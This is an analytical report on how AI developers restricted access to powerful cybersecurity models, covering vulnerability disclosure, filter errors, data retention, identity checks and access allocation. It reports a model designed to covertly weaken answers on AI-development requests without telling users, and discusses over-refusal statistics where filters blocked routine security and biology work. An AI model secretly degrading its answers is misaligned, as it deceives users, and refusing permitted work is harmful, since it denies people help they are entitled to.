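For about two months, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme worked with maintainers, researchers and security companies to prepare a response. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, and large web hosts received fixes before the public release. But word leaked early (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*), and people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. In the two days before the release, the British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

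The existence of the flaws seems to have leaked more widely than the technical details. Whittaker judged that the secrecy agreement had largely held. Still, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before the patches. The attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

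Attackers tried the exploit on a large scale after the patches came out on October 21, but in late October SC Media UK still found no sign of the mass break-ins that many had expected (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Some break-ins were serious, however. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and broke into a network connected to the US government. In November, another flaw reopened the same route of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

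Defenders mostly stayed ahead of attackers, but they had some luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit and many servers were still unpatched at the end of October. The two months of preparation probably prevented a lot of damage, because the largest hosts were ready when everyone else learned the details. This depended on people agreeing whom to tell and when, not on Mythos. That is why OpenAI's new disclosure plan, as described in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

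### What did defenders find without Mythos?

Public models were finding serious flaws before Glasswing began. By March, Anthropic had used Claude to find more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software. One of its researchers, Nicholas Carlini, found several Linux flaws with Claude Code, the company's public coding tool. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) quotes him saying that he had never found a flaw of that type before.

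Public models could also speed up repairs. Anthropic launched Claude Security on a public model, Opus 4.7, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched for Anthropic by November. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but Anthropic convincingly attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, without having to report each flaw to a volunteer and wait.

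The most impressive result outside Glasswing came from another restricted model. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that confirmed 948 Linux flaws and wrote a patch for each. The computing cost $1.2 million in total, or about $1,270 per flaw. The flaws would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. Kernel developers still have to review the patches, but they have less to do when a report comes with one.

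None of these efforts is a fair comparison with Glasswing, because the teams searched different software with different budgets, and Glasswing's partners included some of the world's best-staffed technology companies. A better test would give Mythos to one team and the best public model to a similar team, with the same code, money and time, and count the flaws repaired after six months. It is reasonable to think that Mythos increased discoveries substantially, but until someone runs such a test, nobody can say how many additional repairs it caused.

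### Would wider access have fixed more?

Giving Mythos to more people would probably have done little for most open-source projects. Many new users would have searched the same popular software and found the same flaws, and the extra duplicates would have made maintainers' work harder. VulnCheck counted about 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, nearly eight times the number marked as fixed.

Companies with their own code and engineers had more to gain. Anthropic, for example, has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Most businesses could not use Mythos to look for such problems in the spring. With access, some would certainly have found and fixed flaws that public models missed.

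But an unfiltered public release in April would probably have helped attackers sooner than it protected most organisations. Attackers need only one working exploit, while defenders have to finish every step from confirming a flaw to installing the fix. In the WordPress case, an exploit was available within hours, when millions of sites were still unpatched.

Anthropic could have helped more defenders without an open release. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, without giving them direct access to the model. If it had offered this a few months earlier, more companies could have used the head start to repair their own software, and attackers would have gained much less than from an open release. Anthropic may have lacked the computing power or the controls to do this in April, but that is harder to believe of June, when it released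 Fable 5 to everyone.

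## What does restriction cost legitimate users?

Most people who use Claude Fable 5.2 lose very little to its safeguards because they rarely ask about the topics the filters cover, but security testers and biologists lose much more. Organisations with strict duties of confidentiality are also disadvantaged, because Anthropic by default keeps records of what they ask. Outside researchers can't use the restricted models freely enough to check what the companies claim about them.

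### Why filters block so many honest requests

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and a cautious filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 200 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

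The table compares this filter with two others. The looser one blocks only requests that look more suspicious. The better one tells harmless and dangerous requests apart more accurately.

| | Cautious filter | Looser filter | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 99 | 90 | 99 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 20,000 | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
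| Harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one | 202 | 33 | 30 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern will be similar whenever honest users greatly outnumber attackers. A company can loosen a filter quickly if it accepts that more attacks will get through, but building a better filter takes months of research. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a cautious filter, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch.

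A low average interruption rate can hide frequent interruptions for a few users. Anthropic reported in June that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose that one user in 20 works in security or biology, and that the filters interrupt half of those users' sessions but only 1% of everyone else's. The average would be only about 3.5%, even though the security and biology professionals could hardly rely on the model.

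### Broad by design

Anthropic has been open about most of this. At launch, it called its safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This was a reasonable choice because biologists could still use the Opus models they had before, and everyone else got a better model sooner.

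Users complained at once. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, described customers whose harmless questions the model would not answer. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had redirected his routine work on incident response, threat detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. These were his first tests, not a systematic study. But Anthropic later published a list of what the filters should and should not block, and it classed incident response and log analysis as benign, so at least some of these redirections were mistakes by the company's own standard.

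The new classifier used to fix the Amazon bypass also flagged more harmless requests from programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass.

Useful work is especially hard to separate from dangerous work in biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens or isolating toxins will therefore block some medical research.

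Anthropic's August update to the biology filter mostly helps doctors with clinical questions and people who want to understand a lab result or study for an exam. Working biologists may have noticed little change, because Fable still redirects a large share of questions about virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic advises against using it for professional biology.

Security users have seen a similar partial improvement. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, but the company reported fewer mistaken blocks than at Fable 5's launch. It still warns users to expect frequent redirections, even on routine security tasks.

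### How much weaker is Fable than Mythos?

Fable and Mythos differ mainly in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores shows roughly how much ordinary users lose. Anthropic has published scores for both models on only a few tests. The table lists those tests, along with three for which Anthropic gives only the Mythos result.

| Test | Version | Fable | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 5.2 | 74.6% | 75.3% |
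| Coding work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Complete cyberattacks (CyScenarioBench) | 5.2 | not published | 76.3% |
| Finding known flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | 5.2 | not published | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 5.2 | not published | 85.1% |

A scientist whose work resembles the first test loses almost nothing. Scores are missing for the fields where the gap should be largest. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said its classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, so legitimate users lose almost all of the model's help with those tasks.

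Outside testers found the same uneven pattern in June, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable would not, and once with those questions counted as failures. Counting them as failures lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable from second place to 94th.

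The first of those science scores also shows why redirecting a request is better than refusing it. When Opus 4.8 answered instead, users still got correct answers to most exam-style questions. They lost more on long, difficult work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% on those where Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

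### Do users know which model answered?

Some people can miss the switch to a weaker model, even though Anthropic's apps show a notice. The benchmark testers who used Claude Code had to search separate log files to find out which model had done each task. Customers of a product that runs on the API depend on its developer to tell them about the switch.

At first, Anthropic also hid one restriction on purpose. Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of angry criticism, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

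Anthropic's reason for hiding the filter was that a visible one takes time to build, because attackers can probe it and it has to be robust. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said a hidden filter could be narrower and make fewer mistakes. It would therefore have interrupted fewer honest users.

That benefit was not worth the loss of trust. Someone who doesn't know an answer was weakened may build on it, or give up a good idea because the model's attempt failed, whereas an open refusal would have let them try another tool. The 0.03% figure is also a poor measure of the damage, because every AI researcher who got a disappointing answer now had reason to wonder whether it had been weakened on purpose.

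Some critics otherwise accept safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and objected mainly to the rules on AI development. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the episode strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

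The visible restriction now covers a narrow set of requests, such as those about AI chip design and the infrastructure for training large models.

### Thirty days of records

The 30-day records that Anthropic introduced in June mainly affect businesses that had qualified for zero data retention. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Any single attempt may look like an honest mistake, and the attack can be detected only by comparing the attempts. A spying or extortion campaign may be spread over many accounts and weeks. Records can also reveal that a thief is using a company's login, which protects the customer as well as the public.

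Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and they cannot alter the log of their access. Anthropic keeps data longer than 30 days if it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it.

These protections are sensible, but they don't solve the problem for users who owe confidentiality to someone else. Lawyers owe it to clients, doctors to patients and journalists to sources, and those clients, patients and sources never agreed to let an AI company's reviewer read their secrets. The work that most needs protection may also be the most likely to be flagged. A defence lawyer might ask how a client's malware worked, or a reporter might upload leaked documents about a weapons programme. An automated system could classify either as an attacker.

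Users who don't want their data retained can choose an older model that retains no data, but then they give up the best one. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that retention also "carries real costs for us with customers". That makes it less likely that the safety argument is a pretext for collecting data.

### Who has to hold the records?

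Anthropic's argument shows that some system must be able to compare requests over time, but not that Anthropic must hold the requests itself. The company effectively accepted this on September 1, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that leaves the records with the customer.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design the system, including some of the largest US banks. Many told Anthropic that the law limits who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so any human reviewer had to be one of their own staff. Customers can encrypt the stored records with their own keys, and Anthropic's software sends them any warning of serious misuse or stolen logins.

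Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Until EFS is ready, some Fable customers have a temporary exception. It covers only internal work, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

EFS should resolve most of the conflict for a bank or a hospital group. It helps much less for a lawyer who works alone or a freelance reporter with a personal subscription, because Anthropic designed it for its business products and for cloud platforms. People in small practices have the same duty of confidentiality as those in large ones, but fewer ways to meet it.

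OpenAI wants to keep even less customer data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the company was testing "Private Safety Processing" with early customers. The system is supposed to find patterns of misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, while keeping zero data retention in place. If this works, it will weaken the case for keeping 30 days of full conversations. But an investigator who receives only a signal may struggle to tell an attack from a false alarm, and may have no transcript to learn from when someone invents a new jailbreak. Anthropic's compromise preserves the evidence and lets the customer hold it, which seems the better choice until OpenAI can show how much misuse its system misses.

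### Passports and selfies

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for photo ID, and sometimes a selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company Persona collects and stores the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. It promises to use them only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations, and not to train models. It may have to hand them over in response to a valid legal demand.

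TechRadar reported that some users worried from the start that the company might store and reuse their data. Anthropic's promises address deliberate reuse better than theft. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April showed that suppliers can be a weak point. Theft of facial data is also harder to remedy than theft of a password, because victims can't change their faces.

Identity checks also end anonymity, which some honest people need. Many security researchers publish under pseudonyms because companies sometimes threaten people who report flaws. A journalist investigating a government may not want the provider to have a record linking their real name to their questions. A provider still has good reason to know who is using a model that can break into company networks, but much less reason to ask for a passport in a routine check on an ordinary account.

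### What can outsiders check?

Anyone can buy Fable and test it, and researchers have done so at scale, but they can only measure the model and its filters together. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so a score from June may not describe the product in December. A score measured without the filters would describe a model that the public cannot use.

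The retention rule has also prevented some tests. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning and keeps some of its questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions for 30 days.

Mythos is even harder to study. Government bodies such as AISI have tested some versions, but a university group without approval cannot repeat the company's experiments, check how often the filters block legitimate users, or find out how many attacks the stored records have helped detect. Reporters can check some results from outside the company by asking software maintainers whether the reported flaws were real or by counting the patches. This kind of work showed that Claude's severity ratings were often too high, but it cannot show what a criminal could do with Mythos.

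Anthropic spends a lot on access for scientists. In August, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to research groups at universities and non-profit institutions, and credits worth up to $50,000 for each approved project. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. These schemes help people use Claude for science rather than examine Claude itself.

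Researchers testing Fable 5's safeguards can report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a bug bounty service, and security specialists and biologists can apply to use Mythos in their work. None of these routes suits a sociologist who wants to study how people rely on the model, or a journalist who wants to check a claim about it. OpenAI did better in 2019, when it worked with university researchers to study GPT-2 before publishing the full model. Mythos is far more dangerous than GPT-2, but a provider could let a few academics run approved experiments on its own computers and publish their findings with little extra risk of misuse.

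### Is it fair to burden many people to stop a few?

One answer is that a restriction is fair if it is proportionate, meaning that it prevents enough harm to justify its costs and no milder measure would work as well. In the earlier example, the cautious filter wrongly blocked about 20,000 requests. If each mistake costs an honest user $5 worth of time, the total is $100,000. Suppose one in every 1,000 dangerous requests would have led to an attack costing $10 million. Blocking 99 of them prevents about $990,000 of damage on average, so the filter is worth having.

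But suppose that 95% of those attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model. The filter would then prevent only about $50,000 of damage, half of what it costs honest users. A proportionate restriction may therefore become disproportionate within months, even if the filter and its users stay the same.

Biology is harder to judge this way. A pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a tiny chance of helping to cause one might outweigh a great deal of inconvenience. But nobody knows how tiny the chance is, and the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction. Restrictions can also lead to deaths, if a blocked question delays a treatment. Anthropic's general approach is to block broadly at first and narrow the filter as it learns more. That is a fair response to this uncertainty, provided that working biologists eventually benefit from the narrowing.

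Others object that filters and identity checks treat everyone as a suspect. But the presumption of innocence mainly governs punishment, and sending a question to a slightly weaker model isn't punishment. Airports search every passenger, though almost none carry weapons, and most people accept this because the search is brief, open and the same for everyone.

The objection to restriction is stronger when the burden is long, falls on only some users, or is hidden. A penetration tester may wait weeks while Anthropic checks references and qualifications, while colleagues in other trades face nothing similar. Anthropic was right to abandon its hidden limits on AI research, which were worse because users could not contest a judgement they didn't know about.

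Anthropic also charges users for requests that its biology and AI development filters wrongly block, which is hard to defend. A student whose honest question sets off the biology filter pays for the company's error. Anthropic could instead charge for blocked requests only when an account triggers a filter repeatedly, which would still make it expensive to send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request.

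## Who gets access, and who is left out?

Anthropic first gave Mythos to large American technology companies, then to infrastructure operators and software suppliers in more than 15 countries. Since October, any security team that passes Anthropic's checks has been able to use the model. Access is much wider than in April, but organisations still need money and skilled staff to benefit, and small ones often have little of either.

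### From chosen partners to open applications

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in April. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft sell software, devices or cloud services. Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA make chips or networking equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are security companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank and the Linux Foundation the only non-profit. All eleven are American, and none runs a hospital or a water system. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations that got access.

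The June expansion changed the mix of members, though only some of the new names became public. RTTNews listed the login company Okta, the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, the NATO military alliance, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *BT takes shelter under Anthropic’s Glasswing* (Baldock, 2026) reported that the British telecoms operator BT also joined. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of unnamed organisations in India got access. With so many members unnamed, outsiders cannot work out how many places went to each sector or country.

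| | April 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and more than 40 others | About 150 more | Everyone approved under the Cyber Verification Program; Anthropic's description gives no total |
| Sectors | Mainly technology and security | Also power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware | Any organisation or individual doing defensive security work |
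| Countries | Launch partners all American | New members in more than 15 countries | No list of countries |
| How they got in | Anthropic chose them | Anthropic chose them | They apply |
| Price per million tokens sent / produced | $25 / $125, after free credits | $10 / $50 for Mythos 5 | $8 / $40 for Mythos 5.2 |

The price has fallen by 68% since April, from $3,750 to $1,200 for a large scan in which the model reads 100 million tokens of code and writes 10 million. But many early partners did not pay the April price, because Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in free credits. That would be about $2 million each if divided equally among the first 50 or so participants. The organisations most able to pay therefore got the largest subsidies, although Anthropic wanted them to scan software that everyone else depends on.

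### Small banks, hospitals and local governments

The effect of size on access was clearest in banking. By May, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access to Mythos Preview, as did JPMorganChase, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). Smaller banks did not have direct access. Reuters' sources said one barrier was cost, since the model was five times as expensive as Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best public model at the time. They also said small banks lacked the computing power to use it.

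Small banks without access still learned some of what the large banks found, because the large banks shared it. Some community bank leaders told ProSight, a financial industry association, that they would rely on big banks and industry groups to act as "canaries in the coal mine". This works for flaws in software that both kinds of bank use, but it helps much less with a small bank's own configuration mistakes or with a product from a minor supplier that no large bank buys. In July, GARP, an association of risk managers, quoted the Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that banks of all sizes were worried about access.

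Hospitals had a similar problem and less money to deal with it. In *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Becker's Hospital Review), Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, objected that healthcare seemed to be missing from the first partner list. He said many health systems make little or no profit, buy new tools slowly, and can't easily take clinical systems offline to update them. Hospitals also run old systems for which nobody will ever write a patch. They need to isolate these systems from the rest of the network, and a model that finds more flaws in them is of limited use.

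Hospitals get much of their software from suppliers, so giving those suppliers access may help more than giving it to the hospitals. UNC Health in North Carolina, for instance, was preparing for quicker maintenance as its suppliers planned updates based on their work with the new models. Anthropic at first made Glasswing participants sign nondisclosure agreements, but later let them share their findings with outsiders. This change required little of Anthropic and probably helped excluded organisations more than admitting a few extra participants would have.

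State and local governments in the US got a programme separate from Glasswing, with weaker models. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 in credits for public models such as Opus 4.8, plus training and weekly help from Anthropic's engineers. If every participant got the full $100,000, the money would cover only 150 of the country's tens of thousands of governments. Still, one state's security team reportedly found more than 40 flaws within hours using Anthropic's products, so many governments may have plenty to fix before they need Mythos. In September, OpenAI partnered with the Center for Internet Security (2026) on a pilot for the same kinds of government and for infrastructure operators.

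Even national agencies could be left without access. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA did not have Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, was already using it. Axios could not establish whether cuts and turmoil at CISA had slowed the agency down, so its lack of access may not have been Anthropic's choice.

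### Volunteers and individuals

In April, Anthropic told open-source maintainers to apply for Mythos Preview through its Claude for Open Source programme. OpenAI similarly offered selected maintainers of critical projects its security scanning tool, Codex Security, with credits to pay for it. Both companies chose projects they recognised as important, so they could easily overlook a small library that thousands of programs depend on.

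Maintainers and independent researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2 themselves, but Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals, does not let them develop full exploits. This limit matters most to people whose reports others tend to ignore, because a working exploit may be what gets a bug fixed, as with PHP. But an individual has no colleagues who might notice misuse, and Anthropic cannot ask one person for the background checks and managed networks it requires of a testing firm. The limit is reasonable for an unknown applicant but harder to justify for a researcher with a long public record of responsible reports. Anthropic could accept such a record as evidence, as it already does for in-house teams.

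### Countries outside the United States

In the spring, foreign governments discovered that an American company decided whether their banks and ministries could use Mythos Preview. Euro-area finance ministers demanded access after learning that no EU institution could see what the model was finding, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Japan, Australia and the UK asked for briefings. In April, the chief executive of UBS told investors that the Swiss bank was relying on technology partners that were testing the model, S&P Global reported. Reports conflict on when British banks got access. Computer Weekly put it at the end of April, but a month later the governor of the Bank of England still described the matter as unresolved, according to GARP.

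Rich countries at least had the influence to press their case. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), warns of a widening "global security divide". Banks in emerging and developing economies run much of the same software as banks in New York, so they share its flaws. But they have fewer security staff, less access to the best defensive tools, and supervisors with fewer resources. They also buy more of their specialised software from small suppliers, which take longer to release patches.

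Early access for rich countries could even leave poorer ones worse off for a while. When a Glasswing partner publishes a patch, a bank that installs it the same day is safer, but one that takes three months faces attackers who have learned from the patch where the flaw is. Adrian and colleagues do mention one offsetting advantage, that AI seems less effective against unusual, custom-built systems.

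Anthropic's way of choosing partners works against small countries. Anthropic estimates that an attack on most of its June partners could affect 100 million people. A payment system used by every adult in a country of ten million would fall far short of that figure, even though its failure could stop the whole economy. Anthropic did not present the figure as a minimum for partners, and it said it wanted to reach many more countries. But any ranking by number of people affected will put global suppliers ahead of national infrastructure.

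The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, argued that advanced economies must help developing ones defend themselves, because a weakness anywhere in the financial system will attract attackers. Access to a model is a small part of that help. Adrian and colleagues recommend training, better threat information and technical assistance. They also recommend directing advanced AI tools to the local software suppliers whose mistakes affect many institutions at once. That would make good use of a few licences, since one supplier may serve most of a country's banks.

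### Who should choose?

Anthropic justified choosing partners itself by arguing that fixing code at its source protects everyone who relies on it. Many of the June partners were suppliers or non-profits whose code other organisations use. Each still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic did not think this small group would be enough, and expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

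OpenAI based its approach on a right to self-defence, and wanted legitimate defenders "large and small" to have access. Because access would depend on objective criteria and automated identity checks instead of central selection, a company would not need to know anyone at OpenAI or convince OpenAI's staff that it was important.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, a paper from May 2026, argues that a fully closed model narrows the benefit to defenders, stops others from reproducing results, and leaves everything to "a vendor's private allocation decisions". It also accepts that a broadly available model could make it cheaper to experiment with attacks, so it recommends verified access with monitoring, which is close to OpenAI's approach.

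OpenAI and Anthropic were distributing different things in April, which makes their principles look further apart than they were. Most people in OpenAI's programme got looser safeguards on models that were already on sale. Anthropic was giving out a model that nobody else could use, without filters, when almost all the flaws it had found were still unfixed. One dishonest user could do more damage with Anthropic's model. An identity check confirms who someone is, but not what they intend to do or whether they would do more good with the model than the next applicant.

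The two companies' access policies then became more similar. In May, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, nearly the same group Anthropic had picked, and it later closed its higher tier to individual applicants. In October, Anthropic replaced its partner list with open applications. Both companies now let applicants qualify for routine defensive work by showing who they are, and select applicants more carefully when the work involves attacks.

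Choosing users by importance seems reasonable when a provider can admit only a few, because a leak would be serious and staff can vet only so many people. It becomes hard to defend once the provider has filters and checks that work for thousands.

### One place and three applicants

Suppose a large bank, a rural water utility and a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software all apply for the last place in a restricted programme. The figures in the table are invented.

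| | Large bank | Water utility | Volunteer maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People a major attack would affect | 50 million | 20,000 | 200 million |
| Yearly chance of such an attack without access | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Yearly chance with access | 0.8% | 9% | 1.5% |
| People spared an attack, on average | 100,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 |

If the place should go where it protects the most people, the volunteer gets it. This is close to Anthropic's reasoning in June, but the choice also depends on how much access reduces the risk of an attack. If the volunteer has no time to write patches, that risk may stay at 2%, and the bank becomes the better choice. Counting the people affected also leaves out how badly each would be harmed, and losing clean water is much worse than losing online banking for a day.

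A rule that gives priority to need favours the utility. Its customers face ten times the bank's risk, and it can't afford the outside testers that the bank could hire immediately. Access lowers each customer's risk by one percentage point, more than for either of the others. But access alone would do little for a utility without security staff, which would also need someone to come and do the work. Even CrowdStrike, one of the world's best-known security companies, spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos Preview before looking for bugs, one of its executives told Reuters.

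A lottery would treat applicants equally, giving each a one-in-three chance. It would also make lobbying pointless, which would have been useful this spring. But it is a poor method here because it ignores enormous differences in how many people each applicant could protect. It would be much fairer among 500 similar water utilities competing for 50 places, where any ranking would be mostly guesswork.

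If the place goes to whoever can use the model most safely, the bank will get it, because it has secure devices, trained testers and people watching for misuse. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the report that introduced the idea of differential access, says AI developers have usually worked this way, requiring defenders to be more mature to get more capable models. It objects that developers look mainly at how someone could misuse a capability and don't systematically check whether defenders could adopt it safely, so they needlessly deny some defenders access. Ranking applicants by safety would always favour the organisations that are already best protected.

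Safety works better as a minimum that every applicant must meet. Among those who meet it, the place should usually go to the applicant who will prevent the most harm with it. In this example, that is the volunteer, provided that someone also pays for help with the repairs. The utility should get a service that finds and fixes its flaws, and the bank can wait or pay for testers. A provider can also help applicants meet the minimum, for example by lending a maintainer a secure workspace, so that poor security does not exclude them permanently.

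All three could now apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, and accepting one would not take a place from another. The bank could probably qualify for Red Team Access too. The main difference between them today is whether they can afford the tokens and have anyone to act on the results.

### The kingmakers

Access also gives security companies a commercial advantage, because a vendor that finds flaws its rivals miss can win their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security vendors were scrambling to get the new models into their products. Axios added that selective access suited the AI companies, which could earn money from dangerous abilities ahead of possible stock market listings while keeping those abilities away from criminals.

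Approval has some value even before a vendor has built anything with the model. When ArmorCode, a security company, entered the Cyber Verification Program in August, before the programme included Mythos, the trade press covered it, for example in Lagonsin (2026), *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*. The research firm Forrester thought Anthropic had become the most important partner for every security company, at least until another developer released an equally capable model. It also expected testing firms that charge mainly for finding flaws to lose income, because the model finds them cheaply.

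Competition between AI developers limits this power. SentinelOne, which competes with CrowdStrike, was not among Anthropic's launch partners, but by May it was working with GPT-5.5 as an OpenAI partner. A vendor that one developer turns away can try another, or use an open-weight model with similar abilities. These alternatives didn't help vendors much in April, when Mythos Preview was clearly ahead, and a few months' lead over rivals can be enough for a vendor to win long contracts.

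Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argues that Project Glasswing may break antitrust law. Its members share technical data and best practices in private, and US authorities have said that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody agrees on prices. Singh also thinks regulators could treat the project as a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies act together to deny a rival something it needs, because members can secure their products before competitors outside the group can. She wants regulators to supervise the project so that it doesn't become a front for a cartel.

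The concern about shared information is reasonable, since the members include direct competitors and outsiders cannot see what they discuss. The refusal-to-deal argument looks weaker, because Anthropic seems to have decided by itself whom to admit, and a company can usually choose its own customers. It would need evidence that members had agreed to keep rivals out. Rivals have also been able to apply since October, so any case would mostly concern the first six months.

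Even without a cartel, Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security and also decides which other companies may build scanning products on Mythos. It opened Mythos to Claude Security customers in August. In October it was still not reviewing applications for outside products, and it now accepts them only for some defensive products. The delay may have good safety reasons, because Anthropic can supervise its own product more closely. But competitors had to wait for Anthropic's permission while it was already selling to their customers.

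Anthropic responds to complaints about exclusion by saying that most defenders don't need direct access to the model. In August it argued that the fastest way to help hospitals, utilities and financial firms was to put Mythos inside the security tools they already run. This could reach far more organisations than any partner list.

When approved vendors sell tools built on a restricted model, the protection spreads much more widely than the profit. A hospital that buys such a tool becomes safer, but the approved vendor earns the fee and learns how to build on the model, while a vendor without approval has less to offer. The hospital also has to be able to pay. At launch, Claude Security's Mythos scans were available only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, so a two-person charity could not have bought them.

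### Foreign laws, soldiers and police

Anthropic may also refuse an organisation because of where it operates or whom it serves. Its October rules for the Cyber Verification Program listed the legal and regulatory environment among its reasons, along with the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or compel an organisation to hand over its access. An honest, competent security firm may work in a country where the government can order it to run the model against a foreign target, and checking the firm's staff and passwords would not remove that risk.

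The same rules set out "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Such customers often want exploits so they can use them. A firm that discovers a flaw in a popular phone could report it to the manufacturer, or sell it to a police force that wants to break into suspects' phones. Selling it would leave everyone else's phone vulnerable. Anthropic intended the programme for defensive use, so it has good reason to ask who will receive the results.

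These rules are harder on some honest applicants than on others. A tester can improve weak login security within a week but cannot change their country's laws. People in places with intrusive governments may also need good defences more than most. Compelled access is a risk outside authoritarian states too, since American companies can receive secret government orders. Judging each applicant on how easily someone could misuse its access would be fairer than excluding whole countries, but it takes more work, and Anthropic may not be able to find out what a foreign security service has demanded.

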